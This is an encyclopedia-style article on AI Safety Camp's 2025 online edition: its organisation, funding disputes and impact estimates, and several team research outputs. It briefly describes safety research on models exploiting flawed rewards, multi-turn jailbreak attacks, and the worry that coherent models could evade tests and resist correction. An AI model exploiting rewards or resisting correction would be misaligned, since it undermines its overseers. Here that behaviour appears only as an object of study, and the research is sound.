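# AI Safety Camp 10: the online edition of January to April 2025

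## How the camp works and how the 2025 projects were chosen

AI Safety Camp is a part-time programme in which small volunteer teams spend about three months on a project to reduce risks from artificial intelligence. It recruits for the field of AI safety, which tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, for instance by escaping human control. The tenth edition (AISC10) ran online from January to April 2025. The organisers announced 32 projects, ranging from the mathematics of self-modifying agents to a growth plan for a protest movement, and 192 people got a place on a team.

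The idea for the camp came from Linda Linsefors, who was looking for other AI safety researchers to work with. According to a 2018 account by Linsefors and a co-author, she left the Effective Altruism Global conference in London in November 2017 with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite people to try research together. Tom McGrath overheard her talking about it, Remmelt Ellen met her soon afterwards, and Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson found the Facebook group that she and Ellen had set up. The five planned a small pilot in a flat for 12 people, but 32 researchers applied, so they booked an entire hostel on Gran Canaria and ran a ten-day camp there in April 2018 with five teams. The camp had no teachers. The organisers wanted people who already thought AI was dangerous and needed a way into research, so they did not try to convince anyone of the danger.

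The camp moved online during its fourth edition because of COVID-19. It is aimed at early-career researchers who live outside the San Francisco Bay Area and London, the field's two hubs. *Funding Case AI Safety Camp 11*, the organisers' funding appeal for the edition after AISC10, describes the programme as part incubator, where experienced people find collaborators who may stay with them after the camp, and part talent funnel, where newcomers learn by working on something concrete.

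Ellen, Linsefors and Robert Kralisch organised AISC10. Ellen, who has helped run every edition except the second, coordinated the Stop/Pause AI projects, the camp's category for work to slow, pause or stop the development of advanced AI. Kralisch, an independent researcher in alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), was new to the team and coordinated the conceptual and technical research. Linsefors had also organised the first, eighth and ninth editions, and announced in January 2025 that the tenth would be her last because she was tired of running the same event. Her colleagues hoped to hire a successor who would help Kralisch assess technical proposals and help run the events.

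### From group brainstorming to project leads

For the first five editions, the organisers admitted participants before any projects were chosen. Participants then brainstormed ideas together and formed teams around the popular ones. On Gran Canaria, applicants were admitted on condition that they found a team, which left them unsure of their place. One team of five split in two because one of its topics was too small for so many people. Linsefors (2025), in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, recalls the process as hard to coordinate and "kind of a mess". It sometimes produced teams whose members agreed only superficially about their aims.

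The eighth edition, in 2023, reversed the order. A person with an idea now applies as a project lead ("research lead" in the camp's older posts), and the organisers help turn the idea into a plan. The plan goes on the camp's website, where anyone can apply to join. The lead then reads the applications and picks the team. *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023*, which announced the eighth edition, already gave the lead the final decision on each applicant.

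This let the camp grow because it relieved the organisers of two large jobs, reading applications and assembling teams. Their workload now depends mostly on the number of projects and much less on the number of people who want to join them. *Funding Case AI Safety Camp*, an earlier appeal by the organisers, reports 251 participants in 74 teams across the first eight editions. AISC10 alone accepted about three quarters as many people.

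Linsefors concedes that most participants no longer help invent the projects, but she thinks the change was worth this loss. A few leads have returned to the old approach by leaving their plans open and letting the team decide, despite her explicit warnings about how this can go wrong. She would still like to see more of it, provided that the leads who try it meet a higher standard. A lead is not necessarily a mentor, or even the most senior person on the team.

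### The calendar of the tenth edition

AISC10 began on 23 August 2024 with a call for project ideas, *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp (Virtual Edition, 2025)* (Linsefors, Ellen and Kralisch, 2024). Project leads needed some research experience. A year of a doctorate, an earlier training programme or an internship at an AI safety organisation was enough. Everyone who submitted a first draft by 22 September got at least one call with an organiser. The organisers judged only the revised version, due on 20 October.

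The proposal template that AI Safety Camp gave to applicants centred on a theory of change, which sets out the steps by which the project would reduce the risk from advanced AI and the assumptions about AI and society behind those steps. The template also included prompts for a first step, a backup plan, the most and least ambitious versions of the project, and the skills the team would need. Leads also had to name an output, such as a paper or a piece of software, and consider how their work might make the world worse. Teams normally had three to five members, including the lead.

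The accepted plans went online on 25 October. People could apply to join a team until 17 November, and the project leads had until 22 December to choose among the applicants. After an opening weekend on 11 and 12 January 2025, the teams worked until 25 April, meeting weekly and otherwise setting their own hours. Final presentations were due the following weekend. In *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*, their call for the eleventh edition, the organisers wrote that they would probably host an online conference for the presentations "again", so AISC10 seems to have ended with one.

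Everyone on a team committed to at least 10 hours a week, up from five in *AI Safety Camp 2024*. People could apply to as many projects as they liked but could join only one. This restriction, which did not exist at the eighth edition, was introduced because participants who joined two teams usually ran out of time and dropped out of one. They could still help other teams informally. Leads could apply for a stipend of $1,500 for the whole programme.

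### Linsefors's theory of change

The organisers asked every lead for a theory of change, but during the January 2025 fundraiser someone pointed out that the camp had never made its own clear. Linsefors responded with a ranked list, but cautioned that her fellow organisers might rank things differently.

The camp puts learning by doing first. A newcomer can read about AI safety almost endlessly, and Linsefors thinks the hard step is moving from studying to attempting something. Many more people manage this with others than alone. Some of what they learn is tacit knowledge that comes only from trying. An experienced mentor speeds this up, but she does not think one is necessary, since the field's first researchers had nobody to learn from. She adds that senior people in AI safety have less established know-how to pass on than those in a mature science such as physics. Only the camp's sixth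 edition relied on mentors.

She ranks networking second, and includes in it the formation of new teams and organisations. The move online made networking harder, because participants rarely meet anyone outside their own team, and most were too busy for the activities the organisers put on to mix them. But they do work with the same few people for months, long enough to find out whether they work well together. Leads gain the most, in her view, because a joint list of projects draws far more attention than any one project could alone. Her favourite example of a team that lasted is AI Standards Lab, which grew out of a project at the eighth edition.

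Linsefors ranks direct outputs only third. The limited time supports this ranking. At 10 hours a week from mid-January to late April, each person works roughly 150 hours, less than a month of full-time work, and spends some of that getting acquainted and learning to work as a team. Linsefors also cites comments from former participants, who say they mostly valued what they learned and whom they met. That evidence is weaker because the comments come from people endorsing a fundraiser, though she says they match what she hears from alumni in general. She still wants every project to aim at a real effect on the world, partly because she thinks people learn the work properly only if they are trying to achieve something.

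The fourth is the chance for participants to test whether the work suits them, which Linsefors includes mainly because others keep mentioning it. She describes a participant in the sixth edition who did not feel clever enough for safety research, decided to try it once before giving up, and now does it full time.

### A minimum standard, and the dispute over it

The camp is relaxed about which projects it hosts, which makes sense if skills and contacts matter more than results. The organisers assessed each proposal on four things: its theory of change, its plan and how well that plan suited a remote team with three months, its possible harms, and the lead's ability and commitment. A proposal that met the minimum standard got in. AI Safety Camp had posted its funding case for the next edition on Manifund, a website where projects raise money in public and donors comment. In the discussion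 there, Linsefors explained that projects did not have to compete with one another because the format could expand to hold them all. The organisers were strictest about harm, and turned down any project they expected to advance AI capabilities more than AI safety.

Any one of the three could accept a project without the others' agreement, and the other two would then support it like any other. They chose this rule because they valued variety and knew that none of them would like every project on the list. Linsefors said in January 2025 that Ellen had not yet accepted a project that she herself would have rejected.

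Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and led a project at AISC10, thought the bar for projects was too low. Leong had just donated to the camp and praised it warmly, but wrote in the same discussion that the organisers leave participants to judge which directions are worth pursuing, which asks too much of people new to the field. Leong argued that newcomers would learn how to think about impact if every project had to have a strong theory of impact, and considers researchers who can do this much more valuable than those who can't. Linsefors replied that the camp already requires a theory of impact that makes sense, as one of its main criteria.

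Her reply establishes that the camp filters projects, but Leong's complaint was that the filter is too coarse. The organisers say in the AI Safety Camp funding case that a theory of change has to make sense "under plausible assumptions", and that they may accept a project they do not yet regard as a priority. That is a lower standard than "strong". Linsefors gave a better defence elsewhere in the thread: far more people want to work on AI safety than there are openings, and most of them will learn more on a middling project than on their own. Since projects do not compete for places, dropping a weak one would mostly leave its team with nothing to do, rather than make room for a better project. Tristan Williams, who led a project at an earlier edition, doubted having had enough experience to lead one at SPAR, another research programme, but reported that two team members had since made AI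 safety their main work. None of this fully answers Leong's worry that people who spend their first months on a poorly argued project may learn to argue poorly.

In their December 2024 funding case, the organisers reported 405 applications to join teams, 65% more than the year before, for 19% more projects. This was about 13 applicants per project, up from about nine. Linsefors put the total at 420 in January 2025; late applications may explain the difference, since the deadline was soft. The leads accepted 192 of the 420, or 46%, an average of six per announced project, which is more than the template's normal team size. Linsefors was proud of the acceptance rate and saw no point in turning people away to make the camp look prestigious. Rejected project leads got personal feedback, while rejected team applicants got a general email and, if they wanted it, an introduction to other applicants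 who lived nearby.

### The 32 announced projects

The organisers sorted the list into seven categories.

| Category | Projects | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop/Pause AI | 5 | Slowing or halting the development of advanced AI | A growth strategy for the campaign group PauseAI; a white paper on a global pause in training runs larger than GPT-4's |
| Evaluate risks from AI | 6 | Finding out how AI systems could go wrong, by test or by theory | New benchmarks for sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear |
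| Mechanistic interpretability | 4 | Examining a neural network's internal parts to see how it computes its outputs | Better ways to extract the features, or concepts, that a network represents |
| Agent foundations | 3 | Mathematical theory of agents and how they reason | Conditions under which one agent can trust another |
| Prevent jailbreaks and misuse | 3 | Keeping people from getting harmful behaviour out of a model | Automated attacks spread over several turns of conversation; safety across languages |
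| Train aligned or helper AIs | 5 | Building systems with good values, or systems that help people to work on safety | Advisers that learn by imitating wise people; a tool that automates safety research |
| Other | 6 | Work that fits none of the above | A legal framework for AI rights; brain data as a guide for steering models |

The camp accepts projects that meet a minimum standard, so their plans vary widely in size. Will Petillo proposed a blog post on simulator theory, which treats a language model as a simulator rather than as a tool or an agent. Johannes C. Mayer proposed to work out the algorithms of intelligence and write them directly, instead of producing them through training, so that people could reason about the resulting system.

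Many plans were more specific. Sohaib Imran wanted to test whether models learn to exploit flaws in a reward from reading about such flaws. The team would train some models on texts that describe them, such as the biases of the people who rate a model's answers, train a control group without those texts, and compare how often each group exploited the flaws. Benjamin Kolb planned to test quantilization, a way of making an agent optimise less hard. The agent picks at random from the best few per cent of a reference set of options instead of always taking the top one, which should limit the damage when its goal is slightly wrong. Abram Demski's project on trust concerned properties that "tile", meaning that an agent that has the property and is free to rewrite itself will make only changes that preserve it. An agent could lose a safety property that does not tile the first time it rewrites itself.

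Other leads left their plans open. Roland Pihlakas listed three possible projects and promised to run whichever drew the most interest. Leong's own project, on wise AI advisers, let members pursue anything within the topic, which is close to the loose arrangement Linsefors had warned leads about.

The categories are also rougher than they look in the table. Ellen's own project was an attempt to prove mathematically that fully autonomous AI could never be controlled well enough to stay safe for people. It was listed under the evaluation of risks, although its conclusion would be an argument for stopping. A course on the gaps that AI exposes in existing law was listed under Stop/Pause AI. Two more of the five projects in that category, the white paper on training runs and a video campaign for the protest group Stop AI, had no lead when the list came out and could go ahead only if somebody volunteered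 to lead them.

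## How the edition was paid for and the appeal of January 2025

The camp's money troubles began when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Some of the camp's earlier grants had come from FTX money, and the administrators of a bankrupt company can demand such gifts back (a clawback). AI Safety Camp froze $255,000 in case of a clawback. In June 2023 the freeze took away a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and Ellen and Linsefors decided to run the ninth edition as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme financed largely by the investor Jaan Tallinn, but they could spend it only on stipends.

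Early in 2023 the organisers had asked Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, to replace the frozen money, and it declined. Under *Funding Case AI Safety Camp*, Ellen explained that the camp did not fit Open Philanthropy's programmes, which favoured university courses and people identified as highly talented. He added that his criticising the funder online for supporting AI companies had not helped.

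On 24 January 2024, Ellen and Linsefors warned in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they had no savings left to work unpaid again. Five donors had offered $7,000 on Manifund, but the money would be returned unless the total reached $28,000. The appeal narrowly succeeded. By April, according to *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, the two organisers had just enough to pay themselves for one more camp and almost nothing for stipends. In mid-2024, Ellen announced that they had found funds for AISC10's salaries and for back pay, with some left over for participants in low-income countries and for a third organiser on a trial basis. He did not say where this money came from.

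### What the tenth edition cost

AISC10 spent $189,000: $110,000 on salaries for three organisers, $76,000 on stipends, $2,000 on reimbursing teams and $1,000 on software. In late 2023 the organisers had estimated that a minimal edition would cost $58,000. That would pay two people for four months but leave the teams without continuous support once their projects had begun. They wanted $313,000 for a normal edition. Most of the $124,000 shortfall was in stipends, for which the normal budget set aside $185,000.

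In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen lists $65,500 raised through Manifund for AISC10, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from SFF's speculation grantors, who can make small grants before the main round is decided. This total of $103,000 is $86,000 less than the camp spent, and the difference presumably came from the funds found in mid-2024. SFF made no main grant that year. The feedback was that about 100 projects had overwhelmed the programme, and that money had become tighter after Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationalist community, from which many AI safety projects come.

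### The appeal for an eleventh edition

Ellen posted *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"* on 21 January 2025, nine days after AISC10's opening weekend. The appeal sought money for the eleventh edition, as the tenth was not at risk, and had raised $6,000 by then. If it did not reach $15,000 by 1 February, the fundraiser would end and the donors would keep their money. The organisers set four targets.

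| Target | Projects | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 | No full edition; Ellen and Kralisch support projects in their own fields on $18,000 each |
| $40,000 | 25 | The eleventh edition, with $30,500 each for Ellen and Kralisch |
| $70,000 | 35 | A third organiser, to help assess technical proposals and run events |
| $300,000 | 40 | Stipends for project leads and team members |

The two lowest targets relied on about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, so raising $15,000 would be enough to pay two people $18,000 each. Going from $15,000 to $40,000 would add 15 projects at about $1,700 each, and going from $40,000 to $70,000 would add ten more at $3,000 each. Going from $70,000 to $300,000 would add only five more projects, but would also support more than 150 participants.

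Part of the case for funding the camp was that it would be needed later. Ellen conceded that many other programmes now train newcomers, and that the field's bottlenecks were now management and money for salaries. But he expected institutions to recognise the risks of AI and create many more jobs. If the organisers had left by then, someone would have to rebuild the camp from scratch, which would cost more than keeping it going.

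### The track record

The appeal relied mainly on the outcomes of earlier projects and participants: at least $1.4 million in later grants, 43 jobs in AI safety and 10 organisations founded by alumni.

The grant total is accurate, but three of the projects on Ellen's list received more than four fifths of it: one on policy for high-risk AI ($594,000), one on whether advanced AI is inherently unsafe ($305,000) and one on modelling cooperation ($240,000). The second appears to be Ellen's own line of work, since he reports the same sum for the project he leads on proving AI uncontrollable. SFF, which also funds the camp, gave about half of the total. The grants show that some camp projects could persuade funders afterwards, but they are weaker evidence about the typical project, which received nothing.

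The count of 10 organisations includes any that an alumnus later founded. Ellen names only three that grew out of conversations at the camp: Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab. The 43 jobs seem to include some of the founders, because the itemised list has only 29 other jobs, not counting internships and a contract. The nine editions had roughly 410 participants, so there is about one known position for every ten people, and the organisers say there are others they don't know about. One of the jobs was at OpenAI, and the organisers consider positions there net negative.

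The testimony is more specific about the camp's effect on careers. Lucius Bushnaq, who took part in the sixth edition, continued his camp project for two years and ended up at Apollo Research, a safety organisation. He thought he might never have worked in the field otherwise. Marcel Mir joined the ninth edition straight after a law degree, worked on a way for AI developers to disclose their training data, and was about to move to Brussels for a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology. JJ Hepburn estimated that the camp brought forward full-time work by at least 18 months, and Ariel Gil of AI Standards Lab estimated at least a year.

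These accounts come from supporters of a fundraiser, but Linsefors also mentioned a participant who regretted joining because the time would have been better spent learning other things. Hepburn and Gil describe an acceleration. Bringing someone into a field 18 months early is valuable, but much less so than adding a researcher who would otherwise have done something else.

### Arb Research's estimate

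The organisers had commissioned a study of that second effect. Their January 2024 appeal gave the study's preliminary result of one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* shows how its main investigator, Sam Holton, reached that estimate.

Holton's team looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project and any follow-up to it. Removing those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed course. A survey of all editions drew only 24 replies. Four respondents called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going.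 If the camp was pivotal for nobody who ignored the survey, the rate would be 1.6%. Holton's final estimate was 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

The cost follows from dividing a yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000 by the number of converts among 100 participants. There are four combinations:

- low budget, high conversion: $6,000 per researcher
- low budget, low conversion: $12,000
- high budget, high conversion: $30,000
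- high budget, low conversion: $60,000

The headline range covers the middle two estimates and is narrow only because it leaves out the best and worst cases. The assessment uses a figure of about $40,000 when comparing the camp with the $80,000 cost of funding an existing researcher for a year.

The larger problem is that the study has no comparison group. People apply to the camp because they already care about AI safety, and some of the eight would have entered the field without it. Arb Research acknowledges this. A better test would follow applicants who narrowly missed a place and count how many were publishing a few years later. The study also did not judge the quality of anyone's research. A commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* objected that a few researchers produce most of the value, so counting new researchers is the wrong measure.

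The assessor also had ties to the camp. Arb Research added a note saying that its directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp, and that they and the organisers could comment on the report before publication. Holton had no such connection and investigated independently. Still, the report gives Leech as its example of a typical researcher the camp produced, and Arb Research is one of the organisations in the camp's track record.

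For AISC10, $189,000 divided among 192 accepted applicants is about $980 each, or somewhat less if the project leads are counted. If Arb Research's headline range held, that money would have produced between 6 and 16 new researchers. The full range of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher gives 3 to 32. Applying either range to AISC10 is a stretch, because they rely on a rate from much smaller editions in which the organisers, not the project leads, chose the participants. These figures also leave out the participants' own time. At about 150 hours each, 192 people would put in nearly 29,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work, most of it unpaid.

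The camp is cheap by the standards of its field. Marius Hobbhahn, an alumnus, guessed that it cost about a fiftieth as much as MATS, a selective full-time programme that pairs participants with established researchers. He thought MATS had the larger effect, but that the camp was clearly worth continuing at its price. Arb Research had no comparable data for MATS, but found that grants for a year of retraining in AI safety averaged $53,000. It tentatively concluded that creating a researcher through the camp was slightly better than funding a typical project.

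That conclusion holds only if the field is short of researchers. Arb Research says that producing more researchers will not help if the field is short of money to employ them, and Ellen's own appeal named salary funding as one of the bottlenecks.

### Stipends and reluctant donors

John Salter, replying to the January 2025 appeal, suspected that stipends made up more than 80% of the costs and brought less than 20% of the benefit. Linsefors calculated that they were 76% of the full budget and more or less agreed about the benefit. She said this was why stipends came last in the list of targets. She thought stipends for people in low-income countries were probably worth the money, but that it would be better to save the rest for future camps.

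AISC10 had already moved in this direction. It offered $1,000 each to 42 team members from low-income countries and turned down 81 other requests. Stipends made up 40% of its spending. Country of residence is a crude test of need, but assessing each request individually would have taken the organisers a lot of time. Ellen argued for paying more widely because a stipend makes people commit and spares them a side job. Leong, who led a project at AISC10, said the stipend had eased financial worries and left more attention for the work. But the camp has run editions without stipends, and AISC10 filled its teams even though most members received none.

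Gergő Gáspár, who founded an AI safety group in Hungary and had received a stipend at an earlier camp, also thought the money would have been better kept in reserve. He admired the camp's record and blamed its difficulties mainly on how the organisers presented and ran it. In his view, donors could not fund technical research and advocacy separately, weak projects put off strong project leads, the organisers explained their choices poorly, and some funders did not want to be associated with Ellen's public positions.

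Ellen replied that separate fundraising would split the camp into factions, and he did not want to earn more or less than Kralisch. Each organiser spent at least half of his time on work for the whole programme. On prestige, the organisers answered that they were not trying to attract well-known researchers, who can find collaborators without the camp. They also wanted evidence that restructuring would bring in money before they tried it. The head of the Open Philanthropy team that had assessed the camp denied that the camp leaders' involvement in protests had influenced the decision to turn it down.

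Gáspár also worried that donors were copying one another. He had met dozens of people who liked the camp, did not know why it lacked funding, and took the lack of funding as a bad sign. The comments on the appeal partly support this. Austin Chen of Manifund gave $1,000 but hesitated to give much more, partly because he did not understand why others were not giving. Bushnaq gave $5,500 and was inclined to ignore the usual funders because he thought they had underrated the camp from the start.

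### After the appeal

The appeal eventually raised $45,115, enough for a full eleventh edition but not for a third organiser. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a further $200,000 for the camp, including a $110,000 pledge to match outside donations. In the S-Process, several evaluators estimate the value of giving each applicant more money, and Tallinn decides how much to rely on each evaluator. The whole sum came from the Freedom Track, one of three panels. Two of that panel's three evaluators, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, had already praised the camp in public. The appeal opened with a quotation from Mowshowitz, and Watson had brought projects to several editions and donated $200.

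In a matching drive before the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp let donors of $5,000 or more choose an area of work, much as Gáspár had proposed. Two donors gave $15,000 for Stop/Pause AI projects and a third gave $5,000 without conditions. SFF's matching money was to pay for low-income stipends, team expenses and a $10,000 salary raise. Kralisch accepted 19 of 31 research proposals for that edition, and the number of Stop/Pause AI projects doubled to 10.

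For the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp asked for $126,000 to cover salaries and project costs, and up to $180,000 to plan further ahead and look for another organiser. In late January 2026, Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* reported no pledges yet towards the $20,000 minimum on Manifund, with six weeks to go. SFF would match donations until 31 March and still had $90,000 of its pledge unclaimed. A later version of the appeal gave the remainder as $50,000.

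## What the research teams produced

AI Safety Camp announced 32 projects for AISC10 in October 2024. In *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, AI Safety Camp (2025) reported on 27. Six announced projects do not appear:

- new benchmarks for sycophancy
- a study of how much more existing models could do with better prompts and tools
- a way to stop models learning from rewards for harmful behaviour
- a scheme for rating answers that people find hard to judge
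- a simulation of agents that build simple causal models
- a lobbying and communication strategy for PauseAI

Shivam Raval's project on interpretability and deception was not on the original list. A team missing from the outputs post may have given up, finished late or never sent in a summary. The post lists roughly 170 people, including project leads, while about 220 had places in January. Six missing teams of average size would account for most of the difference.

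Several teams changed what they studied. Sohaib Imran's plan to study how models learn to exploit flawed rewards became a study of how they revise their beliefs. Lukasz Bartoszcze's project on safety across languages became a survey of representation engineering, a family of methods for finding and editing concepts inside a model. Alice Rigg planned to study bilinear models, a type of network designed to be easier to interpret, but her team worked on one of Google's ordinary models instead. The organisers had approved the earlier plans, so their assessment is a poor guide to the research these teams went on to do.

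The camp had 22 research projects, not counting the Stop/Pause AI projects and Ellen's project on uncontrollability. At least five led to papers, and most of the others produced posts, software or a short talk. This modest output fits the organisers' view that what people learn matters more than what they produce.

### Do language models update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem?

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. The old odds are multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose a stranger's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, with even odds. The stranger then mentions liking "social observers", which an Austen reader is four times as likely to say as a Shakespeare reader. The odds of Austen go from 1:1 to 4:1, so the probability rises from 50% to 80%.

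Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether language models do the same. They recorded the probability that a model gives to each author's name before and after the evidence. In separate runs, they recorded the probability that it gives to the evidence after each name. For two candidates c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, this gives two quantities:

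- expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]
- observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

For a perfect reasoner in the example above, the expected and observed updates both equal log 4, or about 1.39. A model that moved only to odds of 2:1 would have an observed update of 0.69. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates across the dataset. It measures whether the two rise and fall together, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would still score a perfect 1. The team therefore also reported the slope, which would be 1 if the updates matched in size.

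The team used GPT-4o to write test material in ten categories, which yielded 6,460 comparisons. It then tested models from five families, with between 140 million and 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). The smallest GPT-2 model scored 0.48, and the largest Qwen 2.5 model scored 0.74. Across all the models, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. But a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters scored 0.66, higher than a GPT-2 model with 1.6 billion.

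The slopes were much less impressive, ranging from 0.30 to 0.48 for the smallest and largest models in each family. These models therefore updated less than half as far as their own probabilities implied. They updated in the right direction in 64% to 76% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Imran and colleagues suspect the models under-update because the evidence phrases are far less probable than the short names, but leave the question open.

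They chose a correlation because the obvious alternative, the average gap between the two updates, favors uninformative models. If a model gave every word the same probability, its actual and expected updates would both be zero, leaving no gap between them. This may explain why an earlier study by Fluri and colleagues found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

The result comes only from small models that had not been trained further to act as assistants. The probability a model gives a phrase may also be a poor guide to the belief it would act on. And the test takes the likelihood of the evidence from the model itself, so a model that is quite wrong about Austen's readers could still score well.

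Imran and colleagues expect coherent models to be easier to predict and instruct, but also harder to test without the models noticing. If such models had coherent goals that conflicted with human ones, they might pursue those goals more effectively and resist correction. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also applies the metric to models playing games, both to the beliefs they state and to the beliefs a probe reads from their internal activity.

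### Can models do science in an invented world?

Egg Syntax's team wanted to know whether language models can form and test hypotheses about something truly new, or only recombine what was in their training data. Testing this requires a subject that the training data does not cover, which is hard to find. Egg Syntax had been working on a solution since May 2024 and published the code as *zorple-science* (eggsyntax, 2024). The code randomly generates a small universe, which cannot be in the training data because it did not exist before the experiment. Its objects have qualities and numerical properties, and some can act on others and change them. All the names are nonsense words, so ordinary associations provide no clues. The model runs experiments in this universe, proposes causal rules and answers questions about them.

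*Numberwang*, a simpler pilot published in January 2025, tested whether models could discover a hidden rule that fits some lists of whole numbers and not others. The models had to propose a hypothesis, test it and revise it. Egg Syntax wrote 60 rules and sampled ten of varying difficulty. The design follows psychologist Peter Wason's classic experiment on human reasoning.

In the main experiment, the team found that the leading models of early 2025 could discover randomised laws in toy domains, but not reliably. The team produced slides and a talk, and *General Reasoning in LLMs*, Egg Syntax's page for the series, still lists the full write-up as forthcoming. Without success rates or a human comparison, it is hard to tell how unreliable the models were. Egg Syntax nevertheless considered the question answered, arguing that models usually learn to do reliably what they can already do unreliably.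 If progress continued as expected, Egg Syntax gave an 85% chance that language models would contribute meaningfully to AI research and an 80% chance that they would match most people at most cognitive tasks.

The first of these forecasts had come true by late 2026, when AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research.

### Planning, and what sparse autoencoders leave out

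Rigg's team ran two projects on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Both used sparse autoencoders, which split the activity in one part of a network into thousands of features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to a recognisable word or idea.

The first project was about planning in language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To finish a rhyming couplet, it could pick the rhyme when it reaches the end of the second line, or pick it in advance and build the line towards it. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found Claude 3.5 Haiku picking the rhyme in advance. Features for "rabbit" were active before the line began, and suppressing them made the model end the line with "habit" instead.

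Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this idea into a general test. A model is planning for a later word if one of its features meets two conditions:

- The feature promotes that word, meaning that the word is among those the feature makes most likely.
- Suppressing the feature early on changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later word from the output.

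If a feature promotes the word but matters only just before it appears, the model is improvising. Checking every feature at every position would take about four million tests per prompt, so the team first isolated the 20,000 to 30,000 features that account for most of a given prediction, then suppressed related ones in groups.

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions. The features behind "habit" responded to the rhyme's sound and to the idea of compulsion. They affected the output only at the last word, so Gemma improvised the rhyme, unlike the larger Claude model, which had planned ahead.

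The team then took 60 short programming problems that Gemma could solve, and found both planning and improvisation, sometimes within the same answer. One task was to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active when Gemma wrote a comma eight tokens before the "1". When the team suppressed the feature, Gemma closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test. The base version of Gemma, before instruction tuning, also planned, but did worse on the problems that required planning. Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning refines an ability the base model already has.

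The team left two kinds of undecided cases out of its figures. In some, the later word also appeared in the prompt, so a feature for it may merely reflect the prompt. In others, suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense, which proves little about planning. The method can detect only plans for a specific word that the autoencoder represents as a feature, so a plan stored in some other form would look like improvisation.

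This makes the team's second project relevant to the first. An autoencoder never reproduces a network's activity exactly. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* explains that the activity equals a weighted sum of features plus an error term, and that nobody knows quite what the error term contains. The team studied the part of Gemma that makes a verb agree with its subject when a clause comes between them. Deleting the error terms there destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a narrow group of features in the later middle layers repaired it.

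One possible explanation is that the errors contain half-finished features, which the network spreads over several layers and which an autoencoder trained on a single layer cannot detect. To test this, the team needed a crosscoder, a similar tool that covers several layers at once, but got stuck training one. It also tested a rival idea, that the errors contain logical combinations of simpler features, such as "A and not B", but the results were inconclusive.

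Later work supports the suspicion that sparse features miss something important, although it does not show which of the two explanations is right. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* identifies a compact component of a model's activity whose removal raised prediction error 7.5-fold. Removing the 787 sparse features most closely aligned with that component raised the error only 2.9-fold.

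### Soft optimisation

Benjamin Kolb's team compared methods of soft optimisation, which limit how hard an AI system pursues its goal. Training usually rewards a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a strong optimiser tends to find cases where the two differ. Kolb had already worked on soft optimisation at the camp's eighth edition, where Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues looked into its foundations (*AISC team report*, 2023).

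Quantilization, the method that Kolb favoured, starts from a reference policy, a way of behaving that is mostly harmless. Suppose this policy chooses among 100 actions with equal probability. Ninety-nine are ordinary and earn rewards between 0 and 5. The last exploits a flaw in the reward, earning 20 but doing real damage. An agent that maximises reward always takes this action, while a quantilizer that picks at random from the ten highest-reward actions takes it one time in ten. That is ten times as often as under the reference policy, but the increase cannot be larger, however large the mistaken reward, so the average damage can rise at most tenfold.

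The usual way to restrain a language model during training works differently. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new policy, reference policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. The best policy under this objective multiplies each action's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With β set to 1, the agent in the example would choose the harmful action more than 99.99% of the time. A higher β would make that choice less likely, but would also make the agent less responsive to real differences among the ordinary actions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues more generally that a KL constraint would not reliably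 keep an agent from reaching near-maximal reward.

Quantilization is hard to apply to long chains of actions because nobody can list all the chains and rank them. Kolb's plan, *Scalable Soft Optimization*, replaces "the best tenth" with a threshold. The agent should behave as the reference policy does when that policy's total reward exceeds the threshold. In practice, this means capping the reward smoothly at the threshold and then using a standard learning algorithm. Exploiting a flaw adds almost no reward beyond the cap. This method matches the target behavior exactly only where the agent controls everything that happens. If luck plays a part, it can make the agent too bold or too cautious.

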